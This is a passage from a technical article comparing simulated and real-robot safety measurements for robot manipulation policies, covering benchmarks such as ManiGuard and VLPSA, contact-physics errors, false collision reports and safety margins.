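| Task | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction, standard | 84.7 | 74.7 | 68.0 | 26.0 |
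| Interaction, person or objects shifted | 88.7 | 85.3 | 80.0 | 30.0 |
| Interaction, reworded instruction | 83.3 | 73.3 | 68.7 | 20.7 |
| Avoidance, still hand | 55.3 | 50.7 | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Avoidance, moving hand | 58.7 | 54.7 | 50.7 | 4.7 |
| Avoidance, unfamiliar hand and object | 51.3 | 50.0 | 42.7 | 0.7 |

Many of the failures involved no contact. With unfamiliar hands, π0.5 collided in 10% of rollouts and succeeded in 51.3%, so it failed without a collision in almost 39%. Cui and colleagues describe policies that stop, oscillate or run out of time. A planner that knew the exact positions succeeded in 87% of rollouts without any collision, so most of these tasks have a safe solution.

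Raising the number of demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 reduced the collision rate on these tasks from 12.7 to 10.0% for π0.5 and from 20.0 to 11.7% for OpenVLA-OFT. A version of π0.5 trained on demonstrations without obstacles collided in 60.3% of rollouts. Cui and colleagues don't say which tasks that figure covers, so it may not be directly comparable, but it suggests that policies need demonstrations of obstacle avoidance to learn it.

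Oddly, seven of the eight policies did better with a moving hand than with a still one. Some of the differences are small, and the moving-hand tasks may be easier, since each level has its own five tasks. The hands also move predictably, back and forth along a line or around a circle at a steady pace. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated people lack the unpredictability and spontaneous variation of real ones.

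A safe label assumes that the person will keep moving as simulated. Suppose an arm passes 5 cm from a hand that is circling away from it. The simulator labels the action safe, which is correct as long as the hand keeps circling. But a real person might notice a falling cup and reach into the arm's path. The paper's trial on a real robot doesn't test this, because the robot had to avoid a fragile bottle rather than a person.

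### Slower in simulation, no gentler on the real arm

In an earlier study, *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024) tried to teach an arm to make gentler contact. They trained a policy in the Gazebo simulator and transferred it without further training to a real UR5, an arm designed to work near people. The arm had to grasp a cube, either on a clear table or with a fixed bar in the way. No people took part, so the study tested contact with objects only.

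The safety version of the reward subtracted fixed penalties for collisions with the work area, the cube or the bar, for moving a joint too fast, and for hitting something at more than 250 mm/s. The 250 mm/s limit comes from the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. The researchers compared a policy trained with this reward to one trained with an ordinary reward, in about 20 real-world trials per task. The paper gives no units for contact speed and force, but metres per second and newtons would fit its limits.

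| Measure | Clear table, ordinary | Clear table, safety | Bar, ordinary | Bar, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at contact, simulated | 0.439 | 0.231 | 0.264 | 0.209 |
| Collisions per trial, real | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.737 | 0.421 |
| Collisions with the bar per trial, real | – | – | 0.316 | 0.053 |
| Joint-speed violations per trial, real | 0.200 | 1.050 | 0.263 | 2.053 |
| Force at contact, real | 34.89 | 37.11 | 24.12 | 31.98 |

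With the bar in the way, the safety reward reduced real collisions, but the average force at contact rose by a third. On the clear table, the safety reward nearly halved the simulated speed at contact. By the formula above, the force should also have nearly halved if the same bodies met in the same way. On the real arm, the force rose by 6%, and the policy broke the joint-speed limit about five times as often.

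These results come from a few contacts. The collision count on the real arm also includes bumps against the cube, which the safety policy may have touched more often because it attempted more grasps. Abbas and colleagues recorded speed in simulation but force on the real arm, so we can't tell from their data whether the policy hit things faster on the real arm than in simulation or whether lower speed failed to reduce the force.

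Abbas and colleagues suspect the physics engine, ODE. They warn that the way it computes contact points strongly affects the calculated force and the resulting speed. A flat gripper pressed against a table touches it over an area, but an engine typically represents that area by a few points. Suppose four points share a push of 80 N equally, at 20 N each. If the engine finds only two points at the next step, each carries 40 N. Under a limit of 30 N per point, this would count as a violation, although the total push hasn't changed. The force rule in LIBERO-Safety may have this weakness, because it seems to use the largest force at any one contact.

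Adding up the forces at all the contact points solves that problem for a steady push, but not for an impact. In an engine that gives each point its own spring, four points make the contact four times as stiff as one, which doubles the peak force in the formula. The number of points can depend on how finely someone modelled the gripper, which doesn't affect how much the blow would hurt.

A laboratory can measure this error for its own robot by driving the arm into a padded force sensor at several speeds, repeating the impacts in simulation and comparing the peak forces. Without this check, simulated force may still distinguish a light brush from a hard blow, but it can't reliably show whether a contact is just above or just below a safety limit.

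## How far simulated labels agree with real robots

A simulated safety label can disagree with what happens on a real robot because the simulated shapes or contact physics are wrong, the simulated scene lacks a hazard, or violations are defined differently in simulation and on the real robot.

The robot's model can have the wrong shape, as can the filled-in mugs and cupboards described earlier. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real links bend and vibrate under load, while simulators usually treat them as rigid. An arm that sags 5 mm while holding a heavy pan can hit a shelf that the simulated arm clears by 3 mm.

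A simulator's contact physics can be wrong even when every shape is right, because engines simplify it for speed. Besides soft contacts like MuJoCo's, *CLASH* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes engines that replace the round limit on friction with a flat-sided one, so the friction force may point in the wrong direction. For example, an engine that limits friction separately along two axes allows up to 41% too much friction along the diagonal between them.

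A modest error in friction can reverse a label. When a robot slowly pushes a glass, the glass slides if friction with the table is low and tips over if it is high. The boundary lies at

μ = b/h,

where μ is the friction coefficient, b the distance from the centre of the base to its edge, and h the height of the push. With b = 3.5 cm and h = 10 cm, the boundary is 0.35. If the simulator uses 0.3 and the real table has 0.4, the simulator labels the push safe, but the real glass falls over.

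Other labels are correct for the simulated room but not for the real one. In a kitchen, a kettle's cord may hang over the edge of the counter, where a passing arm can catch it. If nobody modelled the cord, the simulator labels the movement safe, however accurate its physics. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated scenes tend to have clean layouts without the irregular detail of real ones.

Finally, a simulator and a laboratory may count different events as violations. If a gripper brushes a glass without moving it, a contact rule records a violation, while a person watching the real robot may see nothing wrong. Laboratories also add protections that simulators leave out, such as virtual walls that stop an arm before it reaches a surface. If a virtual wall stops the real arm 5 cm above the table, the arm won't hit the table as its simulated copy does, even if the policy gives both the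 same commands.

### Collisions with invisible surfaces

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, September 2026) checks how often MuJoCo reports a collision between objects that are visibly apart. The paper is mainly about a run-time filter, also called VLPSA, which builds a map of occupied space from depth measurements and adjusts a VLA's movements to keep the whole arm, and anything it holds, out of that space.

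They tested the filter in SafeLIBERO, the tabletop scenes with added obstacles that SafeDojo also used. Each method attempted 16 tasks 50 times at each of two obstacle positions, for 1,600 rollouts per method. The unfiltered policy was π0.5, fine-tuned on the original LIBERO tasks.

An earlier rule for these scenes counted a collision when the obstacle moved by 1 mm. Wilkinson and colleagues instead checked every contact in the MuJoCo simulator to see whether the visible meshes overlapped. If the meshes did not overlap, they attributed the contact to collision geometry that extends beyond the visible object and did not count it. They also counted a collision when the obstacle moved without MuJoCo recording a contact, which happened in fewer than one in ten of the collisions they tracked.

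Of the unfiltered policy's collisions, 89% passed this check, compared with only 41% of those with the filter. The filter's design probably explains the difference. It works from surfaces that a depth camera can see, so it lets the arm pass close to an object, where the arm can touch the invisible rim of the collision geometry. Without the filter, the arm more often drives straight into the object, so the drawn shapes overlap too.

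The error in the label therefore depends on the policy, which distorts comparisons. The last row of the table is a rough estimate that assumes the 89% and 41% apply to rollouts as well as to individual collisions.

| | Unfiltered π0.5 | With the VLPSA filter |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with a collision that survived the check | 76.9% | 8.8% |
| Share of collisions that survived the check | 89% | 41% |
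| Implied rollouts with any reported collision | 86% | 21% |

The filter cuts collisions to a quarter of their former level in the raw count and to about a ninth in the checked count. The raw count understates the improvement because false collisions make up more of the total once the filter has removed most of the real ones.

The same effect can mislead training. Suppose an engineer allows a collision in at most 10% of rollouts. A policy with the filtered results above would meet that limit on checked collisions (8.8%) but exceed it on raw ones (21%). If training used the raw count, the Lagrange multiplier would keep rising, and the policy would learn to avoid surfaces that don't exist.

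When Wilkinson and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 1 mm rule, every statistically clear difference between methods remained. In this case, the choice of rule mattered more for the size of an improvement than for whether there was one.

The simulator may also have caused some of the 41% of collisions that survived the check. When the arm touches an invisible surface, the impact can push it off its commanded path and into the visible object. The drawn meshes then overlap, so the collision survives the check even though the invisible surface caused it. Other collisions survived because they happened when the depth cameras did not detect the obstacle, or when an object slipped in the gripper and stuck out farther than the filter allowed for.

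The audit also uses the drawn mesh as its standard, which can differ from the real object. It therefore measures disagreement between two sets of shapes inside one simulator, and it can't show what share of the collisions left after filtering would have happened on a real table. The researchers did run the filter on a real Franka arm that put a banana in a bowl among clutter, but they present those runs as demonstrations, not as a count of collisions.

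### Small errors over long rollouts

A false-collision rate that looks negligible for one step can spoil many rollouts. Let p be the chance that the simulator wrongly reports a collision at a given step, and T the number of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that a completely safe rollout contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

With a false-report probability of p = 0.1% per step and T = 300 steps, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. To keep that chance at 1%, the simulator could make no more than about one false report in 30,000 steps.

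Suppose a researcher filters 1,000 demonstrations of this length, 100 of which contain a real violation. Even if the simulator catches all 100, it would also flag about 233 of the 900 safe ones, so 70% of the 333 demonstrations the researcher discards would be safe.

Real errors are rarely independent, because a badly fitted shape causes false collisions for as long as the arm stays near it. If the same number of wrongly labelled steps came in runs of ten, only about 3% of safe rollouts would contain a run, but those rollouts would all show the same kind of behaviour. For example, if a cupboard's collision geometry is solid, the filter removes every demonstration that reaches inside, and the policy never learns to reach inside.

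The simulator is less likely to miss a longer contact, because it can detect the collision at any step. If it misses 30% of contact steps independently, it misses a one-step tap 30% of the time but a five-step contact only 0.2% of the time. The misses are not independent if the object has no collision geometry, in which case the simulator will miss the contact however long it lasts.

An engineer can remove isolated false collision reports by requiring several flagged steps in a row. This also discards brief real impacts, and it does not remove the sustained false reports that occur when a robot reaches into a cupboard that the simulator models as a solid block.

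### Three policies in simulation and on a real arm

None of this shows how closely a simulated violation rate matches the rate on a physical robot. Peng and colleagues compared the two rates directly for ManiGuard, using their three strongest fine-tuned policies (π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6).

The researchers built physical versions of one Clutter scene and one Cabinet scene. They shortened the Cabinet task so that it ended once the drawer was open and its path clear. Both in simulation and on a real Franka arm, each of three policies attempted each scene 30 times in its standard form and 30 times in an altered form. In 15 of the altered runs, the target object looked different, and in the other 15, the objects were in different positions. This gave 12 conditions, with 360 runs in simulation and 360 on the real arm.

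All values below are counts out of 30 runs.

| Scene | Policy | Safe successes, simulated | Safe successes, real | Violations, simulated | Violations, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, standard | π0.5 | 24 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Clutter, standard | π0 | 23 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Clutter, standard | GR00T N1.6 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, altered | π0.5 | 18 | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| Clutter, altered | π0 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
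| Clutter, altered | GR00T N1.6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Cabinet, standard | π0.5 | 12 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Cabinet, standard | π0 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Cabinet, standard | GR00T N1.6 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 21 |
| Cabinet, altered | π0.5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Cabinet, altered | π0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Cabinet, altered | GR00T N1.6 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

Across the 12 conditions, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for safe success, and only 0.09 for violations. In Clutter, the simulator recorded no violations in 180 runs, while the operator of the real arm recorded 57.

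Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. The claim about which policy is safer holds only for safe success, which ranks the three policies identically in all four settings. In the altered Cabinet scene, π0.5 had the lowest violation rate in simulation, with 4 violations in 30 runs, but the highest on the real arm, with 19. Simulation gave six clear pairwise rankings by violation rate, all in Cabinet, and only two held on the real arm.

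Even the agreement on safe success is weaker than it looks. All four settings rank π0.5 first, π0 second and GR00T last, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Safe success also depends heavily on whether a policy can do the task at all, so a simulator that measured only skill would probably have produced much the same ranking.

### Testing the low correlation

Thirty runs are too few to estimate a violation rate precisely. Six violations in 30 runs is a rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 37%. π0.5's six simulated and four real violations in the standard Cabinet scene are therefore consistent with the same underlying rate.

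However, chance cannot explain the whole result. The 95% intervals for the simulated and real rates don't overlap in four of the 12 conditions: the three altered Clutter conditions and π0.5 in the altered Cabinet scene. A rough calculation from the spread of the counts suggests that noise of this size would lower a perfect correlation to about 0.9, far above 0.09.

The correlation is also uncertain. With 12 points, its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so simulated and real violation rates could still be moderately related. The interval is calculated as if the conditions were independent, although they share policies and scenes.

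In the published counts, simulated and real violations have a correlation of 0.79 across the six conditions with standard scenes and −0.80 across the six with altered scenes. Six points are too few for either correlation to be precise, but the totals follow the same pattern. Altering the scenes reduced violations from 27 to 19 in simulation but raised them from 33 to 90 on the real arm. The simulator seems to have failed mainly at predicting the effect of changing the scene.

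The altered scenes may also have been the hardest to match. Peng and colleagues matched the physical scenes only approximately, and if an object was moved a few centimetres farther on the real table than in simulation, a reach that was safe in simulation could cause a collision. This weakens any comparison of exact rates, particularly for Cabinet. Misplaced objects are a less convincing explanation for Clutter, because the full benchmark recorded no violations in 5,775 simulated Clutter rollouts, which covered 55 tasks and many object positions. If placement were the only problem, some of those rollouts should have had violations too.

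A human operator judged the real runs, while software judged the simulated ones from exact positions and angles. The operator might have counted wobbles of less than 30 degrees, which the software would have ignored. But an operator who was strict in every scene would also have raised the count in the standard Clutter scene, which was only 4 violations in 90 runs, compared with 53 in 90 after the scene changed. The operator may still have judged unfamiliar scenes more harshly. A second person could test this by scoring videos of the real runs against the software's thresholds, without knowing which policy was in control.

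A low correlation also doesn't prove the labels were wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap (the difference between simulation and the real world) from the performance gap (the difference in how well the same policy performs in each). The ManiGuard trial measures the performance gap. Real camera images could have led π0.5 to move differently, and the simulator might have labelled those movements correctly if it had run them.

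Measuring label error directly would require a different experiment. A laboratory could record each real run, repeat the same movements in a simulated copy of the scene, and compare the two labels step by step to count the false collisions and the ones the simulator missed. A simpler test for Clutter would be to push a simulated glass over on purpose and see whether the monitor reports it. If it does, the simulated objects may be too stable, or the policies may move more carefully in simulation than on the real arm.

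Even with these objections, the trial is good evidence that a low simulated violation rate cannot replace a measurement on the real robot. It is weaker evidence about how large the difference usually is, since it covers only one physical scene per family, and Peng and colleagues call it an initial study. Simulated labels can still be useful for training. In the real trials of OopsieVerse and SafeDojo, policies trained with such labels caused fewer unsafe contacts than policies trained without them. A label can teach a policy to avoid fragile objects even if the simulator is wrong about how often the policy would have hit them.

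In both simulation and the real world, GR00T sometimes knocked over the object in front of the drawer before opening it. Simulation can therefore help researchers find ways a policy fails, even when the simulated failure rate is wrong.

### Adjusting the simulator to real runs

The most direct remedy is to measure what the real robot does and correct the simulator to match. Kadian and colleagues did this for navigation by changing how the Habitat simulator handles walls. Correcting simulated physical contact is harder because each pair of objects may need its own correction.

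A study by He and colleagues reduced the number of real collisions needed. They first simulated 100,000 impacts in MuJoCo with random speeds, impact points, friction and damping, and trained a small network to predict how the objects would move after each impact. A Franka arm then struck a real semi-cylindrical block about ten times while 16 cameras tracked the motion.

The researchers first kept the network fixed and used these recordings to find the friction and damping values that best reproduced the real impacts. Then they trained the network on the same recordings for about ten updates, to correct errors that no choice of those values could remove. Stopping early kept it from memorising the ten examples. In the finished simulator, the network simulates collisions between objects, and MuJoCo handles everything else.

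The corrected simulator predicted the motion after real impacts more accurately than MuJoCo did. A reinforcement learning policy trained in it also succeeded about twice as often on a real task that required repeated pushes. These results are encouraging for labels that depend on what happens after contact, such as whether a pushed bottle slides into a glass.

*CLASH* did not test safety labels, however, and its method would leave many label errors in place. The network runs only after MuJoCo has detected a collision, so it cannot correct false or missed detections. It predicts velocities after the impact, but a damage or injury rule would need the force during it. Each network also covers only one pair of shapes. A scene with 20 different objects has 190 pairs, which would require 1,900 real collisions at ten per pair.

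Rebuilding a real room in simulation from photographs or scans can include objects that a designer would have left out. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, the resulting images can be very realistic, but methods that infer how drawers and doors move from video still leave a considerable gap between simulation and reality. A scan also doesn't show objects added to the room later, such as a cable left on the floor.

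### Wider safety margins

An engineer who can't remove an error can allow for it by labelling an action unsafe whenever the robot comes within a set distance of an object. This catches more real collisions but also labels more harmless actions as unsafe.

In this invented example, the simulated distance between a gripper and a glass differs from the real distance by a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 mm. In reality, one movement presses 2 mm into the glass and another clears it by 8 mm.

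| Margin | Real contact labelled safe | Harmless pass labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 34% | 5% |
| 5 mm | 8% | 27% |
| 10 mm | 0.8% | 66% |

The right margin depends on how the labels will be used. Losing many harmless near passes can be acceptable when filtering a large set of demonstrations. It is a problem for a policy that has to take a glass from a crowded shelf, because nearly every useful movement comes within 10 mm of something. For a collision predictor, another option is to treat steps within the margin as uncertain and leave them out of the training data. A margin doesn't help when an object is missing from the simulation, and it adds to the false collisions caused by an oversized collision shape.

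VLPSA uses a margin of this kind at run time. It checks a finite set of points on the robot's surface and enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between those points, so that no part of the arm between two points can reach the real obstacle. On SafeLIBERO's Object suite, the filter raised the share of rollouts without a collision from 26.8 to 94.2%. Safe success rose from 20.8 to 38.2%, but overall success fell from 49.5 to 39.0%. With the AEGIS filter, only 73.5% of rollouts on the same tasks were free of collisions, but 68.2% completed the task.

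This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin, because the two filters differ in other ways. AEGIS encloses a single obstacle in a smooth shape and protects only the end of the arm. Wilkinson and colleagues also attribute some failures to the policy trying to pick up an object that the filter kept it from touching. But the results fit the expected trade-off, in which stricter avoidance prevents collisions but sometimes blocks the task.

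### Measuring force on the real robot

Sensors on the real robot can replace an operator's judgement with a measurement. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) call contact measurements the most physically grounded evidence now available, though researchers don't yet collect them in a standard way. One system they cite ends a trial as a failure if the force exceeds 30 N for three consecutive steps.

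The result of that rule depends on several choices. As Kim and colleagues write it, the test uses only the largest force component along any one axis, so a push of 28 N along each of three axes would pass even though the total force is about 48 N. A blow lasting two steps would also pass, however hard it was. The survey warns that the result also depends on the threshold and the quality of the sensor.

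The sensor's position also matters. A sensor at the wrist detects when the gripper touches something, but not when the elbow hits a shelf. Sensors in the joints can detect the elbow's contact, but the software must first separate the contact force from the forces that move the arm.

Force sensing would help most if the simulator and the real robot applied exactly the same rule at the same rate. A disagreement could then no longer come from the definition of a violation, so the researchers could look for its cause in the shapes, the physics or the scene. They could also compare more than yes-or-no labels. One measure in the survey is the share of contact time during which the force exceeds a limit, which would distinguish a robot that briefly presses too hard from one that does so throughout the contact.

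### Making the gap part of the safety argument

All these remedies leave some error. Kim and colleagues therefore propose treating the reality gap as part of the safety argument, the reasoned case that a robot is safe enough to use. They warn that a policy may still complete its task on the real robot while relying on a safety assumption that no longer holds. In the altered Clutter scene, the three policies completed 49 of 90 real runs, and 28 of those 49 involved a violation, although every completed run in simulation had been safe.

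An argument of this kind would list what the simulated result depends on, such as the accuracy of the shapes, the range of friction, the objects that may be present and the definition of a violation. It would then give evidence for each. Mathematical guarantees also need their assumptions listed and supported. VLPSA's proof that the arm will not collide assumes that its map includes every obstacle and that the arm follows its commands closely. Collisions still occurred in 8.8% of simulated rollouts with the filter because these assumptions sometimes failed.

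More simulated runs can't close the gap between simulated and real violation rates. If a policy has no violations in 180 independent runs, its violation rate is below 1.7% with 95% confidence by the usual calculation. For the Clutter scene, that bound would have been correct for the simulator, but the rate on the real arm was 32%. The confidence level accounts only for random variation between simulated runs, not for differences between the simulation and the real scene.

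The proposal is a way of reasoning, and the survey offers no experiment showing that it prevents accidents. It does clarify which real tests are necessary. To claim with 95% confidence that a policy violates a rule in fewer than 5% of runs, a laboratory needs 59 real runs without a violation. The runs must be independent and come from the conditions the claim covers, and a change to the policy or the room would require new runs. Peng and colleagues carried out 360 real runs for their comparison, so 59 runs are practical for a single policy and a narrow task.
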